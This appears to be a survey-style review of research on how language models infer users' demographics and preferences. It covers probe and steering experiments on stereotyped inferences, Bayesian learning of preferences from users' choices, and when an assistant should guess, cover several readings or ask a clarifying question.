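When users didn't state their background, the models inferred it from stereotypes. After conversations that mentioned stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Some updating is reasonable, because liking miso soup is slight evidence about someone's background, and these artificial users had no true background for the model to get wrong.

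The clearer errors came when users stated one identity and then mentioned interests associated with another. Gemma's probe readings favoured the stereotype over the stated identity for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In those cases, the probe chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama's probe readings mostly matched the stated identity, except on gender, where the probe assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For example, a man who told the model his gender and then said he likes designing clothes could still be classified incorrectly.

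Models rarely stated these inferences when asked directly. In conversations where users had not stated their demographic group, fewer than about 2% of answers to questions like "What is my race?" named the group that the conversation stereotypically suggested. The inferences did appear in responses to indirect requests. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama answered a request for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models also stated demographic guesses in response to questions that contained no explicit information about the person asking.

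Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the readings by steering. When the user had stated an identity, they steered the models towards it. By the end, the stated group was the least surprising one in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it was in all of them. The models also mentioned the group more often in their answers. When the steering factor N was too large, the answer broke down into nothing but the group's name.

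Where the user had stated nothing, they steered towards "no information", which generally failed. Answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This isn't too surprising, because steering adds a vector to the activations, and here the vector represented whatever distinguishes "Hello, I want to ask you some questions" from an introduction with a trait in it. The traces of six rounds of stereotypes were still there. Steering can replace a guess if someone supplies the right answer, but an assistant usually needs help when the user hasn't supplied one.

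### What the model assumes and who the user is

A probe trained on users' true traits may also fail to show what the model believes, because the model may be wrong about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce took up this problem in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They defined a model's "revealed belief" as what it assumes when a request forces it to assume something. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model gives the address of an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives there.

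Suppose x is a conversation, h the model's activations on it, and Â(h) the trait that some method reads from them. Choi and colleagues set two requirements:

consistency: Â(h) = A_revealed(x);

control: after changing h to h′ so that Â(h′) = a′, A_revealed(x; h′) = a′.

In other words, the reading should match how the model goes on to behave, and changing the reading should change the behaviour.

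Researchers trained one decoder rather than a separate probe for each trait. The decoder is a copy of the model that takes in another copy's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Its training data covered 80 kinds of user attribute. For example, a hidden instruction might tell the model that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the instruction directly.

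The most telling test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also completed a survey about themselves. To get the model's revealed belief about a user's gender, the team asked it to write an imagined Wikipedia infobox and an imagined obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations where the two agreed. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time if the sample had similar numbers of men and women. The decoder's accuracy was far below the 94% or more that Chen and colleagues reached with artificial users, though the models and methods also differed.

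The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, and did so better than a linear probe trained on the participants' true genders. Its output therefore reflected something about the model's assumption, which was often wrong. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the decoder matched the users' actual gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% or 6% for asking directly, depending on the wording.

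These experiments also make the male default look less certain. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user in the third person, the character was almost always female. They discarded that prompt as biased and found only two prompts that worked for the smaller model, and none that worked for the larger model or for other traits. A model can apparently lean male by one measure and female by another, so it may not have a single default.

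*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) also extracts what the model believes about the user, whether or not the belief is correct. It compresses these beliefs, which cover inferred intent as well as traits, into a short list of numbers that researchers can read, edit and put back into the model.

### From a reading to a changed answer

Choi and colleagues built one decoder that used a single middle layer of the model and another that used every layer. Both identified user traits about equally well. The team then adjusted the model's activations until each decoder's output changed to a new trait. Only the adjustments made with the all-layer decoder reliably changed the model's behavior. With the single-layer decoder, the model mostly behaved as before, so anyone who checked only the decoder's output would have thought the adjustment had worked.

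*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered Whisper, a speech recognition model, along a direction for the speaker's sex. The share of recordings that a probe assigned to the target sex rose from 5.5% to 99.9%, but the word error rate improved by only 0.24 percentage points. This result may not apply to models that give advice, since transcription may depend very little on the speaker's sex.

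*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models' internal representation of a user's expertise with the reading level of their answers. The representation changed when the prompt mentioned the user's race or gender, which were irrelevant to the question, but the reading level mostly did not. Steering the representation strongly enough did change the reading level, so the representation can affect the answer. The bias also differed between two Gemma models. The smaller one represented white and Black users as more expert than Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one represented low-income, Hispanic and Black users as highly expert.

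A follow-up post to the minimal-pair study describes a similar gap in much stronger models. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same question about salary. It recommended about $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of less than 2%. When asked afterwards what the users earned, it estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly. The models may have worked out the incomes only when asked. If they had inferred them earlier, ignoring them was arguably correct, since what a job should pay doesn't depend on how wealthy the applicant is.

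The results were different for requests about taste. A cheerful book request containing an emoji tended to get romances, and a blunt one got science fiction and thrillers. The author guesses that assistant training has taught models to use demographic inferences in recommendations, but not in advice where using them would amount to discrimination. That fits the examples, but there were few of them.

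When steering does change an answer, it may do so through something other than the named trait. If v is the direction for gender and u is the direction for mood, adding αv to the activations changes the mood probe's score by

u·(h + αv) − u·h = α(u·v),

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Traits that go together in the training conversations will often have directions that overlap. In the follow-up post, steering three small models towards higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. The direction may have carried seniority, confidence or just larger numbers along with status.

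*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a way to measure how much a model uses what it has inferred about a writer, without choosing a particular trait to test. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The features that persist across one person's writing on different subjects would make up that person's "persona". Researchers could then impose one writer's persona on the model while it predicts another writer's text, and measure how much its log loss rises. Nobody has reported results from this test. The rise would also overstate how much knowing the writer helps prediction, because a confident wrong guess about the writer should hurt prediction more than no guess.

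### Why a trait is a poor guide to intent

Even a correct guess about someone's demographics, used well, may reveal very little about what they want. Suppose half the senders of the cover letters are women, and 44% of women and 36% of men want a rewrite (invented figures that keep the overall share at the earlier 40%). Most women and most men want proofreading, so a model that knew every sender's gender should still proofread every letter, as it would without knowing. Gender removes only about 0.005 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which one a sender wants. In the earlier example, unfinished sentences in the draft were enough to change the decision.

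A model that relies on the trait anyway can answer a request the user didn't make. In the minimal-pair study, a user asked for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. With the plain message, the gender probe's reading was male, at 0.88. Adding one emoji changed it to female, at 0.90, and the reply focused more on the user's anxiety and on reassurance. Steering the activations back towards male while keeping the emoji removed that shift. This was a single example, and the emoji moved the probe's reading nearly seven times as far as emojis did on average.

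The user had asked for practical advice both times. The emoji may have been a sign of nerves, in which case either a man or a woman would have welcomed some reassurance. Emojis also flipped the model's reading of the user's mood in half of all pairs, so steering towards male may have removed a fair inference about how the user felt as well as a stereotype about women.

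## Learning one person's preferences from a few choices, from 2025

Knowing a user's gender doesn't help much in predicting what she wants, but her choices are more direct evidence. A traveller who picks the cheaper of two flights reveals something about how much she cares about price. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much language models learn from a few such choices and tried to make them learn more.

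### The ideal observer

Researchers judge how well a model learns from choices by comparing it with an ideal observer. The ideal observer is a program that starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice.

The following figures are invented. A traveller is equally likely to be price-minded or time-minded, and each time she chooses between a cheaper flight and a faster one. Price-minded travellers pick the cheaper flight 80% of the time, and time-minded travellers 30% of the time. If she picks the cheaper flight twice, the probability of those picks is 0.8² = 0.64 for a price-minded traveller and 0.3² = 0.09 for a time-minded one, so

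p(price-minded | two cheaper picks) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 88%.

| Picks so far | Probability that she is price-minded | Probability that she picks the cheaper flight next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| Cheaper | 73% | 66% |
| Cheaper, cheaper | 88% | 74% |
| Cheaper, cheaper, faster | 67% | 64% |

The last column cannot exceed 80%, because even price-minded travellers sometimes pay for speed. The two probability columns also correspond to separate abilities, inferring her type and predicting her next pick.

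How much a choice reveals about a user's preferences depends on the options. If the cheaper flight were also the faster one, nearly everyone would take it, so the choice would hardly change the estimate of what this user prefers.

### Recommending flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this test in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then told which one the user had chosen. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each of these four features, a user had one of five possible preferences: strong or weak for high values, strong or weak for low values, or none. That makes 625 combinations, of which the team used 624, presumably leaving out the user with no preferences.

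After each round, the team tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. The ideal observer started by treating all 624 users as equally likely. The table shows how often several assistants picked the user's favourite flight. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 58% | 81% |
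| Human participants (48 of the 624 users) | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal observer's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Most of the eight models hardly improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points but finished 23 points below the ideal observer. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made much difference. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether newer models trained to reason at length would behave differently.

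The team then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on records of an assistant serving these users. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, the assistant was the ideal observer, which was often wrong in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the ideal observer's guesses than from the correct answers.

Training on educated guesses works better than training on correct answers, even though the correct answers contain no mistakes. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and keep updating. Early on, the correct answer depends on preferences the model has no way of knowing. Two users who made the same first pick may still want different flights in the second round. The ideal observer would recommend the same flight to both, because it bases its guesses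 on the evidence it has.

The training also helped with tasks the models hadn't trained on. Gemma's final accuracy at recommending hotels was 37% without extra training, 53% after training on correct flight choices, and 66% after training on the ideal observer's guesses. In a shopping task with real products and simulated shoppers, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%, and training directly on shopping data worked better still.

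The results were less clear with real people. The team asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose from five sets of flights. Models without extra training did well from the first round but never improved. People's preferences about flights are fairly predictable, so a model needs only a population prior to do well. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option. The models trained on the ideal observer's guesses improved from round to round, but they clearly overtook the originals only in some model families.

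All the assistants did worse with these participants than with simulated users, because the participants' choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The ideal observer did worse than the models trained to imitate it, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the models' greater tolerance of inconsistent choices. The ideal observer may also have done worse because it assumes that all preferences are equally common, which is true of the simulated users but not of people buying plane tickets.

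### Does the trained model use what it has learned?

A model could imitate the ideal observer's recommendations without working out anything about the user. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of the trained Gemma models to test whether they were doing this. The team included two of the original researchers. The model trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the ideal observer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers.

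Linear probes on the middle layers of both models recovered estimates of the user's preferences that resembled the ideal observer's, more closely in the model trained on guesses. To test whether these estimates affected the recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues blended in activations typical of users with a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the ideal observer's would have. The model trained on guesses passed 77% of the time, compared with 52%, close to chance, for the model trained on correct answers. Blending in a random vector of the same size barely affected the recommendations.

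The team also put the preferences that the probes had read from each model into the ideal observer's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on guesses, agreement with the ideal observer rose only from 84% to 86%, so that model was already using nearly all of the information the probes could find. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had information about the user that it didn't fully use in its recommendations.

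These results concern one artificial task and a large intervention, which changed the activations at 33 tokens across eight layers because editing a single token at a single layer had no effect. Still, they are better evidence of a user model than high probe accuracy alone.

### Inferring a type and predicting a rating

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested the two abilities from the traveller example separately. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, four tasks in which evidence arrives gradually. On two of these, coin flips and film ratings, they could compare the models' answers with those calculated for an ideal observer. In the coin task, a model was given 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of small models tended to move too little and those of larger models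 too far towards certainty.

In the film task, the team used ratings from the website MovieLens to build four types of viewer with different tastes. The model received each type's average rating for every film, with labels in place of titles so that it couldn't rely on what it knew about the films. A simulated viewer then rated 50 films one at a time. As the ratings came in, the model gave probabilities for the viewer's type and for their rating of another film.

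Samanta and colleagues measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the ideal observer's as

distance = ½ Σ |p(model) − p(ideal observer)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The table multiplies this by 100, so 0 is a perfect match and 100 means that the two have nothing in common.

| Model | Distance on the viewer's type | Distance on the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
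| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

No model came close to the ideal observer. Some gap was inevitable, because the ideal observer had the full spread of each type's ratings and the models had only the averages. But that doesn't explain why the four models that were best at identifying the type were worst at predicting the rating. The reason may be that larger models put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with the coin. The measure penalises overconfidence even when a model's best guess is reasonable, and the average error in the predicted ratings generally fell or levelled off as evidence accumulated.

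Telling a model which type it had judged most probable slightly improved some models' predictions. The result was similar in a medical task, where simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave about 80% probability to the patient's actual style, but they didn't reliably take it into account when judging how urgent the case was.

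### Before the first choice

All of these learners need a starting expectation of what the user prefers. Companies usually get one by surveying other customers, which is impossible for a new product with no customers. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) instead gets the expectation from a language model and uses a separate program to update it.

The program uses a standard model of choice, in which the probability that a person picks option j is

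p(j) = exp(β · x_j) / Σ exp(β · x_l).

Here x_j lists option j's attributes, such as price and travel time, β lists the weight the person gives each one, and the sum runs over all the options l. The weights have no natural units, so a language model has no basis for stating them. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask it about trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs this traveller would pay to save an hour.

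Suppose the language model answers that the traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, and each franc lowers an option's value by 0.1 (both figures are invented). A train that is an hour faster and 20 francs more expensive has an advantage of 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1, so the traveller picks it over the slower train with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The program centres a normal distribution on the weights implied by the answers and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the user chooses.

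The team tested this on seven datasets of choices by real people, mostly from surveys with hypothetical options. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly before the program had seen any of the user's own choices. The user's details varied by dataset and included age, income and the purpose of a trip.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with user's details | Prior from other people's choices, with user's details |
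|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With the user's details, the language model's prior beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains, on the two travel datasets, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there. Including these details raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. Arcanjo and colleagues concluded that the prior's value comes mainly from knowledge of the task, such as what people generally pay to save time, and much less from knowledge of the individual.

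For London trips, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice from the user closed the gap in accuracy between the language model's prior and the uninformed one. On three other datasets, a gap of 2 to 4 points remained at the last step that every user reached. The gap in log loss lasted longer, so the language model's prior still gave better probabilities even when it picked the right option no more often.

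The team also estimated how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. The estimates were between about 6 and 40 people when judged by log loss, and about 6 at most when judged by accuracy, except for beer, where the accuracy estimate was about 65.

In another comparison, the language model alone predicted the user's next choice from a prompt containing the user's details and past choices. On four datasets, it fell further behind the updating program as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. On the other three, it improved about as fast but started lower. The model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, so stronger models might learn more from a list of choices.

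### Keeping several written hypotheses

Flights and trains have a few attributes that a program can list in advance. Preferences about an assistant's replies don't fit into a list so easily, since one person may want shorter answers and another more caution about medical advice. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, get around this by writing the possible preferences as sentences. Their method, also called HyperTrace, keeps five weighted hypotheses about the user, such as "prefers concise implementation details". It learns from occasions when the user is shown several replies and picks one:

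1. A language model first checks whether the user's pick contains any evidence about their preferences. If it doesn't, as with most greetings and typos, the method skips that turn.
2. At the start of a conversation, the method retrieves stored hypotheses on similar topics or writes new ones.
3. On later turns, the language model revises or replaces each hypothesis in light of what has happened.
4. For each hypothesis, the language model scores every reply by how much a user with that preference would like it. The method turns the scores into probabilities and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability of the reply the user picked.
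5. If a few hypotheses have taken most of the weight, the method resamples, keeping more copies of the likelier ones. It then merges near-duplicates and fills the empty places with different ideas, so that it doesn't settle on one explanation too soon.
6. When the conversation ends, the method blends the final weights into a lasting record of the user.

The fourth step applies Bayes' rule, using a language model's scores in place of known probabilities. In an invented example, a user is equally likely to like short replies or thorough ones, and she picks the shorter of two replies. The language model scores the short reply 4 and the long one 3 if she likes short replies, and 2 and 4 if she likes thorough ones. The probability of her pick is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) = 0.73 if she likes short replies and e² / (e² + e⁴) = 0.12 if she likes thorough ones. The probability that she likes short replies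 rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

In the last step, the share given to the new conversation is

α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − H),

where n is the number of turns that provided evidence and H measures how evenly the weight is spread, from 0 (all on one hypothesis) to 1 (perfectly even). One turn that leaves the weights nearly even, with H = 0.9, gives the new conversation a share of 20%. Three turns that leave H at 0.5 give it 67%.

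Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 people from PRISM, the collection of real conversations that Transluce's researchers also used. After 20 turns, HyperTrace correctly predicted which reply a person would pick 61.4% of the time. The best competing method, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences, scored 54.4%. The same underlying model, GPT-5, scored 51.6% when it was given only the last five turns as examples. On 50 simulated users from another dataset, PersonaMem-v2, HyperTrace scored 37.7% and the running summary 30.4%.

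HyperTrace's accuracy on PRISM also rose by 22 points from the first turn, but later choices may simply have been easier to predict. The comparison with other methods on the same turns is better evidence, although 50 people is a small sample. Twenty turns is also more than a few choices. In a test with fewer choices, the team withheld 80% of the picks. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 55.7% for a lighter version of HyperTrace and from 54.4% to 45.8% for the running summary.

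Because the hypotheses are sentences, a person can read them and spot errors. In one simulated case, a user didn't want the system to remember that they read classic African literature. HyperTrace correctly recorded that it shouldn't assume this, but on the same turn it wrote hypotheses about an interest in postcolonial literature, which ended up in the user's final profile.

### Encoding a user as a vector

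Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, turn a few of a user's interactions into a short list of numbers instead of sentences. They start from LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning a model by adding a small change to each of its large weight matrices. The change is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Chen and colleagues put the user's vector z between them:

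change in weights = B × diag(z) × A.

All users share A and B, which together define a limited set of ways to adjust the model. The numbers in z set how strongly each adjustment applies for one user.

A small network called an encoder produces z. During training, the encoder reads some of a user's interactions, and the adjusted model must predict which responses suit that user in others. A penalty reduces unhelpful detail in z, such as the topic of a particular question. After training, the system can adapt to a new user by computing z from their interactions, which took about 0.02 seconds for a single interaction.

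The table compares this method with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same interactions in its prompt. The scores measure how well the replies suited the user, and higher is better.

| Dataset | No information about the user | One interaction, in the prompt | One interaction, as a vector | Eight interactions, in the prompt | Eight interactions, as a vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
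| HiCUPID | 3.57 | 3.85 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 6.24 |
| PRISM | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 5.01 | 4.87 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.08 | 4.19 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.58 |

With one interaction, the vector did much better than the prompt on HiCUPID and PersonaMem-v2 but only slightly better on PRISM, which contains real people's feedback. With eight interactions, the two methods performed nearly equally well on every dataset except HiCUPID. So an ordinary model learned from examples in its prompt, unlike most of the models in the flight task. But the tasks differ, because an example of a reply that suits someone contains far more detail than a choice between three flights.

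Some of the early advantage on HiCUPID probably has little to do with the individual user. Word overlap between the model's replies and the target replies rose from 0.16 with no information about the user to 0.42 with one interaction, then stayed at 0.42 with eight. If the vector were mainly capturing what was particular to each user, more interactions should have helped. Training the shared matrices on other users' conversations may have taught the model what replies in this dataset generally look like.

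Chen and colleagues found that the vector contains some information about the user. Replies suited users better when the model used each user's own vector than when it used another user's or the average of all users' vectors.

### Types and individuals

Swapping vectors in this way is a useful test, but it can't distinguish knowledge of an individual from knowledge of a type. If half the users want short answers and half want long ones, a vector that recorded only the user's preferred length would work better than a random stranger's vector about half the time and equally well otherwise. A stricter test would swap the vectors of two people of the same type. If each person's own vector still worked better, the system would have learned something specific to that person.

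Most of the other experiments have the same weakness. In the film task, each viewer's tastes are exactly those of one of four types, so the model has no individual preferences to learn. Choosing among four equally likely types takes only 2 bits of information. The model also receives a description of each type in advance, whereas an assistant isn't given a list of the kinds of people who might write to it.

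The flight task has many more users (624), and five choices among three flights can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different patterns, too few to tell every user apart. The ideal observer still reached 81% because users with similar preferences usually want the same flight, so doing well doesn't require identifying the exact user.

Researchers use simulated users because they know exactly what each one wants and can calculate the best possible score, which would be impossible with the people in PRISM. But simulated users are consistent and have only the preferences that someone wrote for them. In the flight experiment, models without extra training performed poorly with simulated users and competently with real ones, since only the real ones had typical tastes. A test on simulated users can therefore underestimate a model's population prior as well as overestimate its knowledge of individuals.

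Even a perfect record of someone's choices would describe her usual preferences, which may differ from what she wants today. HyperTrace allows for this by keeping its current hypotheses separate from the lasting record. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to decide case by case whether to look up a user's past intents or rely on the current context alone. This worked better than always doing one or the other.

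These methods also need evidence of a user's preferences. About half of the turns in PRISM gave HyperTrace none it could use, even though people there were choosing between replies. When someone sends a cover letter with "make this better", an assistant has no choices to learn from unless it offers her some.

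## Guessing, covering several readings, or asking

An assistant that isn't sure what a user wants can act on the most likely reading, write an answer that covers several readings, or ask the user to clarify. The best choice depends on how confident the assistant is, how well one answer can serve several readings, and how users react to questions.

The following figures are invented. An assistant thinks it 67% likely that the sender of a cover letter wants a rewrite. The edit she wants is worth 1 to her and the other edit is worth 0, so a guess is worth 0.67. An answer containing both edits is worth 0.9, because she has to read more. If she answers a question she gets the right edit, but answering costs her 0.05, so asking would be worth 0.95, more than either alternative. But if 20% of users leave when an assistant asks them something, asking is worth only

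0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76,

and offering both edits is best. The table shows how other changes affect the order.

| Situation | Guess | Offer both | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of users leave when asked | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Offer both |
| Nobody leaves | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Ask |
| 20% won't answer, but stay and get both edits | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Ask |
| Something in the draft makes a rewrite 95% likely | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Guess |
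| One answer can't cover both readings | 0.67 | – | 0.76 | Ask |
| One answer can't cover both, and 35% leave | 0.67 | – | 0.62 | Guess |
| Most users correct a wrong guess | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Guess |

With the original figures, asking beats offering both only if fewer than about 5% of users leave, and beats guessing only if fewer than about 30% do. The last row assumes that 80% of users who get the wrong edit ask for the other one, which by then is worth 0.9 to them, so a guess is worth 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. But some wrong guesses can't be corrected. If an agent pays a bill that the user meant to dispute, and the user values that outcome at −1, guessing is worth only 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34.

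Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula for the value of a question, before subtracting its cost:

V(a | h) = E[ max E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max E[U(y) | h].

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, and U(y) is the value of reply y to the user. Each "max" picks the best available reply, and the outer average is over the answers the user might give. For the cover letter, the question is worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 if the assistant can only guess, but only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it can cover both readings in its reply.

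The formula also explains why some missing details aren't worth asking about. In an example from Pranav M R and colleagues, a user requests an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The wood probably matters more if the image is for a furniture catalogue. The user hasn't mentioned a catalogue, so the assistant has to predict which answer would improve the image.

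### What unstated details cost

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, measured how much worse models' answers are when users leave things out. They collected 653 questions posted with pictures on Korean websites. In one, someone had taken a hook off the ceiling and wanted to know how to remove the part that was left. The team had GPT-5.1 rewrite each question to name the objects and supply the missing context, and three people checked the rewrites. Models answered both versions, and another model scored the answers against a checklist.

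All six models tested did better with the rewritten questions. GPT-5 improved from 48.0% to 57.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.5% to 56.7%, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano doubled its score, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Giving GPT-5 web search with the original questions added 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points it gained from the rewrites. Choi and colleagues argue that a model has to understand what the user wants before a search can help much.

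The rewrites also put the contents of the pictures into words, so clearer intent explains only part of these gains. For example, a question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one that named the game *Genshin Impact* and the character who sets the quest, so the models no longer had to recognise either. That may be partly why the smallest model gained the most. The team had removed questions that older models answered well, so the gains on everyday questions may be smaller.

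*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant can recover missing details by asking. Simulated users had one to three hidden preferences and revealed them only in answer to questions. After each question, the assistant attempted the task and a judge model checked the attempt against every preference. The conversation ended at the first success or after ten questions, so assistants had up to ten attempts, which makes the success rates higher than they would be with a single attempt.

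The results varied by topic. With three hidden preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care, but only 20% to 50% on shopping. The order of the questions also mattered. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then formality, then diet, and found the preference on its third question. A small Qwen model spent its early questions on regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until the fifth. The assistants were small or inexpensive models even in 2025, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

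In one version of a summarising task, the assistant showed the user a draft with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's on news articles from 78% to 98%. This supports guessing first when a mistake is easy to correct. But these simulated users knew exactly what they wanted and were willing to explain it. Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real users would often be so engaged.

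### Why assistants answer at once

The assistants in that experiment asked questions because their instructions required it. Without such instructions, assistants usually answer straight away. CLAM (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) was an early attempt to change this. As Pranav M R and colleagues describe it, CLAM has a language model classify whether a request is ambiguous, and prompts it to ask a clarifying question only if it is. It uses a few examples in the prompt instead of training.

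Detecting ambiguity is useful, but a model must still decide whether to ask. If a request has two readings and one is 95% likely, guessing is the best choice in the table. Recent models also seem to need little help detecting ambiguity. Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with missing facts and had them choose how many facts were missing. The models chose "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, but they struggled to work out how many facts were missing, and which ones.

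The habit of answering at once may come from preference training. Labellers may have to compare an edited letter with a reply that only asks a question. The letter will please some senders, but the question hasn't helped anyone yet, so a labeller who scores only the replies shown might give the letter 0.67 and the question 0. This could happen even if no sender would leave the conversation and the question would be worth 0.95 one turn later. Labellers can try to account for the next turn, but they have to guess how it would go.

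Pranav M R and colleagues report that Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) addressed this by simulating the next turn. For each ambiguous question, they simulated users who meant different things by it and had them respond to possible clarifying questions. They then trained the model to prefer the clarifying question that best helped it work out what each user meant. A clarifying question therefore gets credit for the answer it makes possible, as in the value formula. This training covers only one clarifying question, but many requests need several.

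### Answering every reading at once

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list the possible readings of a request and answer each one. In one of their examples, a passage describes several states that ruled Silesia. A user asks when Bohemia ruled there, then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The second question could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it, or the one that ruled in the 14th century, and the model answers all three. In another example, a user asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", and the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. These readings need different database queries, so a single blended answer wouldn't work.

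The training data contained the correct answers to each question but no descriptions of the readings. The model wrote up to five readings with answers and earned a reward that depended on the type of question:

ambiguous question: reward = correct answers found / correct answers that exist;

clear question: reward = correct answers found / answers given.

A model scores 0.5 if it finds only one of an ambiguous question's two correct answers, which encourages it to cover every reading. It also scores 0.5 if it adds a wrong answer to the correct one on a clear question, which discourages it from inventing readings.

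The table shows how often models found every correct answer to an ambiguous question. All the columns except the second are for the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Prompting only | Prompting a 235-billion-parameter model | Training on example answers | Training with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a passage, in conversation | 45.5% | 50.4% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| To a database | 3.8% | 18.3% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
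| To a database, from a collection not used in training | 9.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 49.1% |

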